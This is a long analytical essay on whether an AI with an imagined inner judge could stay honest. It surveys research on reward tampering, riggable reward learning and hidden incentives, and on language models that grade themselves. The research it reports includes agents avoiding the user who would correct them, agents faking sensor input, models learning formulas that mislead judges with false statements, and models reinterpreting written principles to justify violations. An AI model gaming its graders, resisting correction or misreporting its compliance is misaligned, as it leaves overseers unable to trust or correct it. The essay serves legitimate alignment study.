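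The way the judge expresses approval also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse if he drives across it, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses. If that rating were −1,000, the expected rating for crossing would be 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and Arthur would stop.

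A judge can care how somebody behaves without understanding their work. Byrnes gives the example of a string theorist who takes pride in virtues that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. An AI's imagined judge might similarly object to faked results even if it couldn't follow the experiment. But it would need to understand a risk to tell whether the AI was right to leave it out of a report.

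### Learning to be honest or to look honest

In the story, Alex already cares about being honest. An AI would have to learn to care about it from occasions when the real Hugh showed approval. The AI might have been honest on some of those occasions, and on others only seemed honest or made him laugh, but Hugh would have shown approval every time. Byrnes therefore expects that an AI with a straightforward copy of Approval Reward would learn to come across well, and would lie and cheat to do so. He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because what Hugh will do next is easier to predict from how the AI comes across than from whether it is honest.

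Byrnes calls this the "person-first" route to pride, because it starts from someone the learner admires. He has more hope for a "desire-first" route, which he illustrates with a man who loves wine. The man meets other wine enthusiasts, comes to like and admire them, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur because they would think well of one. Similarly, an AI that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling people. Byrnes sees this trait in himself. His favourite plan is for an AI with this trait to advise people on the dangers of more powerful AI, though he writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail.

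Bob's desire also determines who his judges are, which is a drawback if the desire is bad. A manager who loves money may come to admire people who are good at getting it, more than she admires Ruth. When she imagines how they would see her 70 points, she feels proud. She has switched to a different onlooker without giving the first one false information or persuading him to relax his standards.

### Wei Dai's objection

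Discussing Byrnes's post on approval-directed agents, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Dai saw no feedback loop, because a cartoon character, unlike a real person, can't object when somebody goes wrong. Dai also couldn't think of anybody in philosophy or long-term strategy, where mistakes are hard to detect, who worked mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. People in those fields seemed to want the approval of living people.

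Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan for making AI safe, and that it didn't matter to him what most people do. Some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or when those they care about most will despise them for it. If a few people can do this, then brains can do it, and he can try to learn how. He added that the Wright brothers learned a lot from soaring birds, but their plane didn't look like a bird.

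This answers Dai's doubt about how common such people are, but not the objection about correction. Byrnes's examples show that imagined approval can move a person even when every real spectator disapproves. They don't show that the person is right, because Byrnes's description fits both a reformer who defies a corrupt town and a zealot who imagines that God shares his hatreds.

Byrnes's 2026 notes include a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, in which he explored his doubts about whether imagined approval can work without real people. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because they can always imagine getting caught, but a sufficiently capable AI could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable. The pessimist adds that people tend to start behaving erratically or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

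The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, but hardly worries about annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He therefore seems to be protecting his pride in being honest and correct more than his reputation. The optimist also points out that nobody who wants a cartoon character's approval is tempted to brainwash the character, because it doesn't exist.

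The pessimist answers that some people write themselves into fan fiction in which their hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon, but it deserves more attention because these fans write their judge's verdict themselves. Byrnes concludes that virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power only in certain set-ups.

As a form of outside correction, Christiano had recommended that when the stakes are high, Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows. This would bring the imagined Hugh closer to the real one, but it wouldn't correct the real Hugh's own mistakes. It also requires a real person who can answer. The liberal and conservative Christians in Ross's survey disagreed widely about what Jesus would think, and neither group can consult him in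 a way that would convince the other.

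## How such an agent could come to change its judge

An agent that asks what its current judge would think of each plan has no reason to plan the judge's corruption. But the judge can change without anyone planning it, or through a plan that looks innocent. For any such change, it matters whether the current judge would notice it and object.

### Editing the judge

Deliberate editing is the easiest change to notice. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out when an agent would gain from such editing. They use "reward tampering" to mean that an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward and so breaks the link between the reward and the task its designers intended.

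The main example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designers want diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, but the reward function they wrote mistakenly rewards rocks initially. Two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. If the agent crosses a third tile, where the user stands, the user sets both rewards to their intended values. An ordinary reward-maximising agent steps on the switches until rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, and then collects everything.

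Now suppose the agent scores every plan by its current reward function. It leaves the switches alone, but whether it avoids the user depends on which reward function it expects to direct its later actions. If it foresees that those actions will follow whatever reward function it has later, it will avoid the user, because a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will always direct its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

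So a judge that would object to being corrupted may object just as strongly when someone tries to correct it. By the eighth year of the model based on Konow's work, the manager with nobody to correct her sincerely thinks that 90 points is fair. If she foresees that talking frankly with a disinterested friend over lunch would lower that figure to 70, her present standard gives her a reason to cancel the lunch. Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one design for every case. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function is easier to correct, while one that anticipates them protects the function better against accidents.

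These results require the agent's reward function to be private, since an agent whose values others could inspect might change them to convince people that it would cooperate. They also require the reward to depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has. An inner judge like the one Byrnes describes probably breaks this second condition, because people take pride in having high standards. An agent that took pride in its judge would have a reason to adjust it, even if it scored every plan by its current judge. The adjustment might improve the judge, or it might only make the judge look stricter.

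An agent can also leave its judge unchanged but give it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its own camera lens with pictures of diamonds. If the reward function scores what the camera shows, the agent's best strategy is to cover the lens and walk to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to prevent this by scoring what the agent believes instead of what it sees. An agent that knows it put the pictures there doesn't believe it has found any diamonds. Similarly, the Hugh whom Alex imagines knows about Alex's trick because Alex knows about it.

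This remedy stops an agent from lying to its judge, but it works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitably designed agent would have no reason to distort its beliefs on purpose. On Mele's account of self-deception, the manager doesn't distort her beliefs on purpose either. She believes she did most of the work, so a judge who scored her beliefs would approve of the 70–30 split.

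### Choosing what the judge learns from

While a judge is still learning, an agent can influence it by choosing what the judge learns from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so that goal is worth 10 to the child and medicine is worth 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

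Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a good learning process should have. It is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over all the possibilities. It is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine which reward function is right, so that learning consists only of finding out those facts. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either of them reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

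The difference matters to an agent that is learning how strictly to judge itself. Suppose a strict and a lenient standard are equally likely to be right, and the most approval the agent can earn is 4 under the strict one and 10 under the lenient one. If the world settles which is right, and any mentor would report it truthfully, the agent expects

½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7,

and it makes no difference which mentor it asks. But if one mentor always teaches the strict standard and another always teaches the lenient one, and the agent will adopt whatever it hears, it can go to the lenient mentor and be sure of 10. It would pay up to 3 points of approval for the introduction.

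If the agent gives up 2 points, it ends up with 8. The same actions without that sacrifice would have scored 2 points more by either standard, so the agent has accepted a guaranteed loss to secure the judge it prefers. In the career example, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 available from medicine. They prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss by all of them. The best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

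The researchers also trained simulated agents on a grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. In one run, the mother would say "banker" if asked and the father would say "doctor", and the agent already had this information. It still went to ask the mother before collecting the money, so its reward was 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have received by going straight to the money. In another run, both parents would say "doctor". The agent's reward function would stay half banker and half doctor as long as it asked neither parent, so it avoided them both and took the money. Its reward was 4.9 under its own reward function but −0.1 under the correct one.

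The manager does both of these things. She asks the other managers whether 70 points is too much, already knowing what they will say, because she needs to have heard it. She also leaves the folder of work records shut because she would rather stay in doubt than know the answer.

Her present judge does little to stop her, because it is undecided. An agent with a riggable process scores its choice of mentor by the standard it will end up with, and by the lenient standard, choosing the lenient mentor wasn't wrong. If it instead scored everything by its present, undecided standard, it would gain nothing by going to the lenient mentor, but it would also gain nothing by finding out the truth.

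Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To rule this out, the process has to be uninfluenceable.

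Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can forge a note containing a goal it prefers. If the designers instead tell it to pursue the goal they would have put in the envelope had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging a note, because a forgery is no evidence of what they would have written.

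Smith's spectator is a little like the second envelope. The manager has to ask what a person with no stake would think of the split. Her actions on bonus day can't change the right answer, but they can change her estimate of it. The method works only if the agent can work out what would have happened without its own interference, and Konow's experiments suggest that people do this badly when money depends on the result.

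### Change without a plan

An agent that avoids the user or picks a lenient mentor has chosen to do so, and a watchful judge might notice. Byrnes's theory of human motivation suggests that a judge could also change without the agent making any choice that could be noticed. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he notes that people, unlike most agents studied in reinforcement learning, can get a reward merely by thinking. A person will tend to repeat a thought that feels good.

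In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses this idea to explain how people lose touch with their own feelings. Looking for a painful emotion can set it off, so a person with many painful emotions may develop a habit of never looking and eventually lose the ability to look. Similarly, someone who finds a friend's distress overwhelming may shut the friend out instead of helping. Byrnes compares this to how people in a park will pick up one piece of litter, but will sit somewhere else if rubbish covers the ground.

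He also describes a woman called Carol, who admires Doris. Doris cares a great deal about some virtue that a third woman, Ella, lacks. Carol knows that being angry with Ella would look good to Doris, so she may make herself angry by directing her attention in a certain way. The people Smith describes do something similar when they revive old hatreds "by artifice" to escape their own disapproval.

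Byrnes's model seems to imply that the inner judge would change in the same way, though he doesn't apply it to that case. Suppose the manager sometimes pictures a strict onlooker, who gives her 70–30 split 4 out of 10, and sometimes a lenient one, who gives it 10. At first she pictures them equally often, so the split averages 7. Picturing the lenient onlooker feels better, so the odds that she pictures him rather than the strict one rise by 10 per cent a year. After ten years she pictures him 72 per cent of the time, and the same split averages 8.3. After twenty years the figures are 87 per cent and 9.2.

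Neither onlooker has changed his mind, and an engineer who compared each with an earlier copy would find no difference. The strict one would certainly object if the manager told him what was happening, but her habit is not to consult him, and she never forms a plan that she could ask him about.

The inference may not hold for everyone. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that when he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The picture keeps coming back even though it is unpleasant. If people can't always turn away from a harsh judge, the drift will be slower than in the example, and in anxious people the judge may grow harsher instead.

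Experiments on much simpler learners show that an agent that gives no weight to future outcomes can still learn to influence what it will face later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its readers better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it, however long it trains. They wanted to know what could make a learner start acting on a hidden incentive.

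In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to defect or cooperate, and its reward also depended on what it had done in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, it gets ½ more by defecting now. But if it always defects it gets −½ every round, and if it always cooperates it gets 0. Cooperating now therefore raises its reward in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to care only about the current round, hoping it would always defect and ignore the chance to influence later rounds.

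With ordinary training it nearly always did. Then they added an outer procedure that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still optimized only for the present, but the procedure selected the highest scorers, which tended to be agents that had made things easier for themselves a round earlier.

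Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes failed even without an outer procedure. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It mostly repeated its previous choice, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the round before, and it wrongly credited that benefit to its current choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers grew more interested in whatever it showed them, and used it less if they disliked what they saw. Adding the outer procedure made its predictions accurate sooner and changed the readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Less accurate ones changed their readers' interests less than recommenders trained without the procedure did.

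These experiments undermine the assumption that an agent whose planning ignores an incentive is safe from it. They don't show that an inner judge would drift, because none of the learners had one. But if designers gave an agent an imagined judge and kept the versions of the agent that seemed most content or worked most smoothly, they might unknowingly select for lenient judges.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner did to make the future easier would benefit another. This worked well in the simple tests but not with the news recommender. The method would be even harder to apply to an inner judge, because the judge moves with the agent.

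### Choosing whom to admire

An agent's judge can also change because the agent comes to admire different people. On Byrnes's desire-first route to pride, the wine lover comes to admire other enthusiasts and then takes pride in what they would approve of. Byrnes also describes a second mechanism that leads to the same pride. He leans towards thinking it works by a kind of cross-talk between thoughts rather than by a false belief that other people share one's tastes. If so, a very intelligent machine wouldn't simply reason its way out of it.

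Byrnes hopes to use this route to make an AI honest, and he gives another example in which it has a good result. People learn early that it is pleasant to be around those who are kind to them. They come to admire kindness, and then to take pride in being kind themselves. But any strong liking can determine whom a person imagines as a judge in this way, and the wine lover's imagined judges are unlikely to tell him that he drinks too much.

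A strong liking for something may also make the agent stop caring what a judge thinks. In Byrnes's theory, approval is rewarding only when it comes from someone the brain counts as a friend. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he suggests that people move along a scale from friend to enemy when they get in our way. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Alice's brain shifts Beth a little towards the enemy end. Ruth, the fair-minded predecessor whom the manager admires, would get in the way of the extra 20 points. If her imagined objections move her far enough towards the enemy end, her disapproval will stop hurting, though the manager may still remember her views perfectly.

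While the manager still admires Ruth, Ruth's opinion might hold her back, but only if the manager notices that she is beginning to admire other people and asks herself what Ruth would think of it. Once the change is complete, her new judges will approve of it.

Designers could block some of this in a machine. Byrnes would leave out spite and keep everyone on the friendly side of the scale, although he worries that an AI missing a major human emotion might misread people who have it. He also notes that programmers could choose whose approval the AI wants, for instance with software that recognises particular people on video. Parents cannot choose whom their teenagers admire. But even if the programmers chose the right person, the AI might learn only to make a good impression.

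Programmers' own preferences also influence which judges they choose for an AI. Byrnes asks whether he favours a truth-seeking, argumentative AI because he is drawn to building one like himself. He answers that something like this is probably involved, though he attributes it less to narcissism than to the comfort of the familiar.

An AI might also take other AIs as its judges. A commenter on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* asked what would happen if many copies of one system came to want one another's approval instead of ours, and the group's values then drifted. Smith's party men also looked to spectators who shared their passions.

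### Slow drift of the norms

A judge who faithfully applies society's norms will also change if those norms change. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers an AI with two human-like motives. Approval Reward makes it want to follow the norms of people it admires, and Sympathy Reward rewards it for thinking that someone it likes is feeling pleasure. Sympathy Reward alone might lead a powerful AI to put everybody on a heroin drip. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, since nobody the AI admires would approve.

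Byrnes presents the argument about whether this would last as another dialogue between his pessimist and his optimist. The pessimist expects the wish for pleasure to win in the long run. An AI that isn't allowed to break a norm can still shift it slightly, and after enough small shifts people might find the heroin drips acceptable. The AI wouldn't need to intend this; it would only have to keep taking whichever permitted step produced a little more pleasure.

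The optimist replies that the pessimist assumes the AI's virtuous side is stupid and short-sighted. An AI that cared about human norms would notice that its behaviour was steadily shifting them, think this was bad, and stop. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted a long way, though hardly anyone intended it. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single powerful AI could look ahead.

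The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Virtuous motives were supposed to be safe because they concern how one acts now rather than some future state of the world. If the AI also steers the future to protect its norms, it has long-term goals again, and their dangers. The optimist answers that people have both kinds of motive. Someone can care about what sort of force they are in the world, which includes both how they behave today and what they leave behind. The optimist adds that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and a very weak one would do nothing, so there should be a strength in between at which it influences the AI without overriding the rest. The pessimist agrees but says this doesn't help much if nobody knows what that strength is.

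Byrnes concludes that drift is a real danger but an avoidable one. The optimist's reply is good but limited, as the repeated bonus shows. In the first year the manager moves from thinking 50 points fair to thinking 55 fair, and her judge hardly complains. If she had seen all ten years in advance, she would have objected to ending up with all 100 points. Foresight would protect her because her present judge could rule on the whole path at once, instead of leaving each step to a judge who had already accepted the previous one.

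For this to work, the agent has to predict the drift while it still has the standard that would condemn it. A recommender's effect on its readers, or a habit of picturing lenient onlookers, may be hard for the agent itself to predict. Unlike the manager, a machine can keep a copy of its original judge and consult it every year. But a disagreement between the old judge and the new one doesn't show which of them is wrong. Someone who had grown up accepting slavery and came to condemn it, as Smith did, would also disagree with their old judge.

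Real people could help settle such disagreements. Byrnes's pessimist doubts that virtue can last without them, and thinks unchecked power corrupts people. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. This isn't strong evidence, because the optimist admits that Lee's power was never absolute, so people could still have stood up to him. The optimist adds that if human virtue does need occasional contact with reality, the need may come from a setting in the brain that engineers could change in a machine. The pessimist doubts this, because the need seems to come from a dilemma that any learning judge would face.

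### Whether to keep updating the judge

Suppose an AI's judge learns from labels that mark examples of conduct as honest or dishonest, good or bad. The designers can keep supplying labels or stop, and Byrnes finds both options unacceptable.

If the designers keep supplying labels, they run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim at it. Sooner or later the AI will reach a situation, perhaps because of a new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant by them. For example, the manager's boss might label each year's split fair or unfair after reading the manager's summary of who did what. The longer this went on, the more the manager's idea of fairness would become whatever reads well in a summary.

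If they stop, the judge stays the same while the world and the AI's understanding of it change. Suppose the manager had adopted the crude rule that whoever divides a bonus never takes more than half. That protected her colleague when there were two of them. If the team grows to five, the rule no longer protects her colleagues, even though nobody has tampered with it, because she can take 50 points and leave 12.5 for each of the others.

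Byrnes describes a related dilemma about values themselves. Unless designers make some of an AI's present values permanent, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what it will want after great changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth, and the AI may break when those changes come. He says he has repeatedly rejected one approach because of the first half of a dilemma and the next because of the second half. He has decided that both dilemmas are unavoidable, and that people would face them even if nobody could build such an AI.

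The formal results support the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers have to define a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and then rely on those definitions to keep their meaning. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with such a process may ignore a sound correction if its designers gave it the wrong idea of what corrections look like.

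If he had to choose, Byrnes would mostly keep updating the judge and leave its values open, as human societies do. He would trust the AI to look ahead and deliberately preserve the values that matter most to it. He would also start with an AI that only studies problems and advises people, which would delay some of the changes that new technology would bring. But he thinks careful philosophy alone could change how an AI understands the world enough to unsettle its values.

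Much then depends on the optimist's claim that a far-sighted agent would resist drift. Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback in case that claim is wrong. An agent can keep learning its reward function without having an incentive to stop people from changing how it learns. If this learning starts to go wrong, the user can turn it off, and the agent keeps the reward function it has at that point. The fallback protects people only if the user notices the problem in time, and a user whose own norms have drifted along with the agent's may not notice it.

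## What AI systems that grade themselves have done

Nobody has built the agent Byrnes describes, which would get its reward from its own picture of someone it admires. The closest existing systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots. Engineers train them to predict human text, then train them further with rewards, some of which now come from a model's own grading of its answers. Language models have no Approval Reward, and marking a maths answer is very different from deciding whether you have been fair. But they provide the only direct evidence of what happens when a machine's judgments of itself shape its behaviour.

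The results depend on how the judge is related to the model it grades. Engineers can train a model against a separate judge whose settings stay fixed. They can have the model judge itself, so that each adjustment to the model also changes the judge. Or they can give the model a written standard and let it reason about whether its answer complies.

### A fixed judge that the model learns to please

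*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied fixed judges. The researchers treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the final measure of an answer's quality, and trained smaller models to judge answers by imitating those scores. They then trained three other models to get high scores from the smaller judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results.

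Some of the judges gave a score straight away. Models trained on their scores kept doing better with the judge, but after a while they did worse with the authority. Other judges reasoned at length before scoring. Models trained on their scores did very well with the authority too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned a formula that misled judges and didn't do what the user had asked. On a creative-writing test marked by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, a small model using the formula won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with a stronger model.

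The judges' settings, and so their standard, stayed the same throughout this experiment. But the judges were weak, and the models learned in training to exploit their weakness. The models also misrepresented the facts, since the formula relied partly on false statements. Appealing to the authority didn't help, because the same trick worked on it.

### One model as author and judge

A fixed judge can't improve while the model it judges gets better, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed using one model both to answer instructions and to judge the answers. The model wrote several answers to each instruction, scored them, and trained on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. After three rounds, their version of Meta's Llama 2 70B beat several leading models of the time on a popular benchmark, and it had also become a better judge.

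*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports a less encouraging result, from an experiment that involved no training. One model wrote essays, scored them under a different prompt, and then repeatedly revised and rescored them. Human raters scored the essays by the same criteria. The model's scores could rise when the human ratings didn't. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend.

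The model's settings never changed, so its standard could not have shifted permanently. The judge was weak, and repeated revision favoured whatever it overrated. It probably shared the author's weak points, while a separate judge might have had different ones.

Later researchers tried to improve the judging. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the model also judges its own judgments. The paper says the original method did poorly in mathematics and proposes judging solutions one step at a time. Mathematics has since become useful for studying self-grading, because researchers can look up the right answer even when they hide it from the model.

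### Training on self-agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's opinion of its answers with a vote. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. They did not give the model the true answers, and instead counted its most common final answer as correct. Each solution that reached that answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

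At first this worked very well, and the model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as a copy trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward the model was giving itself shot up. By the end, the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

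Ending all 32 solutions with the same answer earns the maximum reward, because the reward measures agreement. This is also easier to learn than solving hard problems.

Even before such a complete collapse, voting can entrench a mistake. Suppose the right answer is 14, but 19 of the 32 solutions give 15 and 13 give 14. Training rewards the 19 wrong solutions, so the model becomes more likely to answer 15 next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training of this kind drives the model towards whichever answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong.

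Making the model try more varied answers does not fix this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't overturn a wrong majority. If a model gives the wrong one of two answers 60% of the time, and a tenth of its answers are replaced with random picks between the two, it still gives the wrong answer 59% of the time.

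Self-agreement is the clearest of these cases of a moving standard. The instruction to reward the majority answer never changed, but the model supplied the answers, so what counted as correct changed as the model did. This is riggable learning as Armstrong and colleagues defined it. It also resembles the manager who forgets her honest view, except that the model had no prior interest in any particular answer. The judge stopped tracking the truth because it measured only agreement.

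The damage may be shallower than it looks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a collapse of this kind, models did about as well as before on tests of programming and general knowledge. Their mathematical reasoning stayed mostly orderly, with a consistent wrong answer inserted at the end. Shafayat and colleagues' model had deteriorated further, since even its reasoning had become gibberish.

Collapse also depends on how much data the model trains on. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems from one competition, it settled on one answer to each and stayed accurate. They think it had nothing more to learn from once its answers to each problem no longer differed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small training sets prevent collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the way problems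 affect one another. An update on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others, so a tendency to agree with itself can spread.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with true answers, and used them to decide when to stop training. They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the trouble considerably. They also had the original model vote once on every problem before training began, and used those answers as the standard throughout. Training then stayed stable, and the model did about as well as it had with fresh votes.

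Keeping the early votes is much like Smith's remedy of general rules and has the same drawback, because any mistakes in those votes stay in the standard. The 1 per cent of problems with true answers provided an outside check, which was enough to show when the judge had gone wrong but didn't correct the judge.

### Judges that change and stay stable

Other researchers have let the judge keep changing but made it harder for the model to influence how it changed. *Co-RL* (2026) paired two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had each provide the other's rewards. Models that rewarded themselves became unstable, while the pair didn't. By the end of training, both paired models scored about 22 percentage points higher on a standard mathematics test than when they trained on their own majority votes.

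This happened because neither model could raise its reward just by agreeing with itself more. If Qwen drifted towards a wrong answer, Llama's answers didn't automatically drift with it. This protection depends on the two models making different mistakes. The other managers were also separate people, but asking them only made the manager more confident.

The Co-rewarding method checks whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of a question, and takes some of its verdicts from a teacher that changes more slowly than the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several such safeguards. It concludes that they make a model less likely to confirm its own mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, and agreement gives "no independent guarantee of correctness". A slow teacher gives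 people more time to notice drift, but it will eventually drift too if the model keeps moving in one direction.

*EvoRS* (2026) deals with open-ended tasks, where nobody can look up the answer. As the model changes, the system proposes revisions to how it scores answers. Before adopting a revision, it runs the old and new versions on the same answers and checks whether the new one fixes a particular failure without breaking what already worked. This is a practical response to Byrnes's dilemma about whether to keep updating a judge, because each revision is tested against the version it would replace. The system still needs a reliable way to tell a repair from a corruption.

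*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes the arrangement most like an inner judge. One model writes guidance for itself and then acts on it, and a single combined reward trains it to do both. The paper reports gains with more than one training method. Because the same internal settings produce the guidance and the action, each can adapt to the other. How far the guidance can be trusted would depend on how much of the reward comes from results outside the model, which it can't improve by judging itself more favorably.

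### Going easy on its own work

A model can favour its own work even if it was never trained on its own verdicts. Programmers use models that review the code they write, and a lenient review can let a bad change through.

One way to detect corruption in the manager's judge was to compare her verdict on her own 70–30 split with her verdict on a stranger's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) made a very similar comparison with ten language models. Each model rated an action for safety or correctness. Sometimes the action was supplied by the user in a fresh conversation, and sometimes it was presented as something the model itself had just done. The action was identical in both cases, so any difference in the ratings came from the presentation.

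The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In a fresh conversation, they rated code that passed its tests above code that failed 99 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 89 per cent when they rated code in the same response in which they wrote it, and to 92 per cent when they rated it one turn later. They were lenient mostly towards code that didn't work. In another test, the models became five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction.

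The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weaker or absent when the researchers inserted somebody else's work into the model's side of the conversation. A company that tests a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well the model will review its own work. Letting the models reason at greater length didn't reliably reduce the bias.

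The facts and the criteria were the same in both conditions, so the models neither hid evidence nor adopted a new rule. They applied the same rule less strictly to themselves, which is close to what Smith meant by partiality. But the models had nothing to gain from a high rating, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were trying to protect themselves.

Studies in which models compare their own answers with other models' answers are harder to interpret. A model that answers as well as it can should think well of the result, just as believers who have changed their minds should expect God to agree. And if it misreads a hard question while answering, it will probably misread it again while grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer and subtracts how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model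 of similar ability. It counts only the difference as self-preference and treats the rest as ordinary bad judging.

Some of the bias seems to survive such precautions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every one placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, and the bias was about 8 per cent smaller when the names were visible. Removing the marking scheme didn't weaken the bias either. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, which suggests that they were responding to something familiar in the answers. An engineer who wants an independent judge should probably choose one from another family, as in Co-RL.

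Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written answers, which removed the familiar style. When the models didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. But scores rose when a selection was labelled as the model's own and fell when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. Khullar and colleagues had found that merely telling a model it had written something did not produce the bias. The two studies used different tasks, and researchers haven't yet established when such a label matters.

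### Arguing that it complied

People who break a rule often persuade themselves that they kept it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a language model in a way that led it to write arguments of this kind. They first taught Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, to write out its reasoning before answering. In each of five settings, they then rewarded it for a particular tendency, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, choosing a safe option over a risky one, or complying with harmful requests. The reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the reasoning.

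They then gave the model a constitution (a list of written principles) that called for the opposite behaviour. The more training the model had received, the less often it obeyed the constitution. It still usually discussed the principles, but increasingly concluded that they supported what it had learned to do.

In one case, the constitution required the model to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff. It reinterpreted a principle about being helpful so that the principle supported this choice, and played down a principle about creating value by writing that it might not even need the larger payoff in a year.

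The researchers supplied the text of the standard afresh each time, so the model couldn't change it. Instead, the model reinterpreted the principles in its own case and played down the consequences of breaking them. As with the manager's difficult clients, it isn't always possible to tell distorting the standard from misrepresenting the facts.

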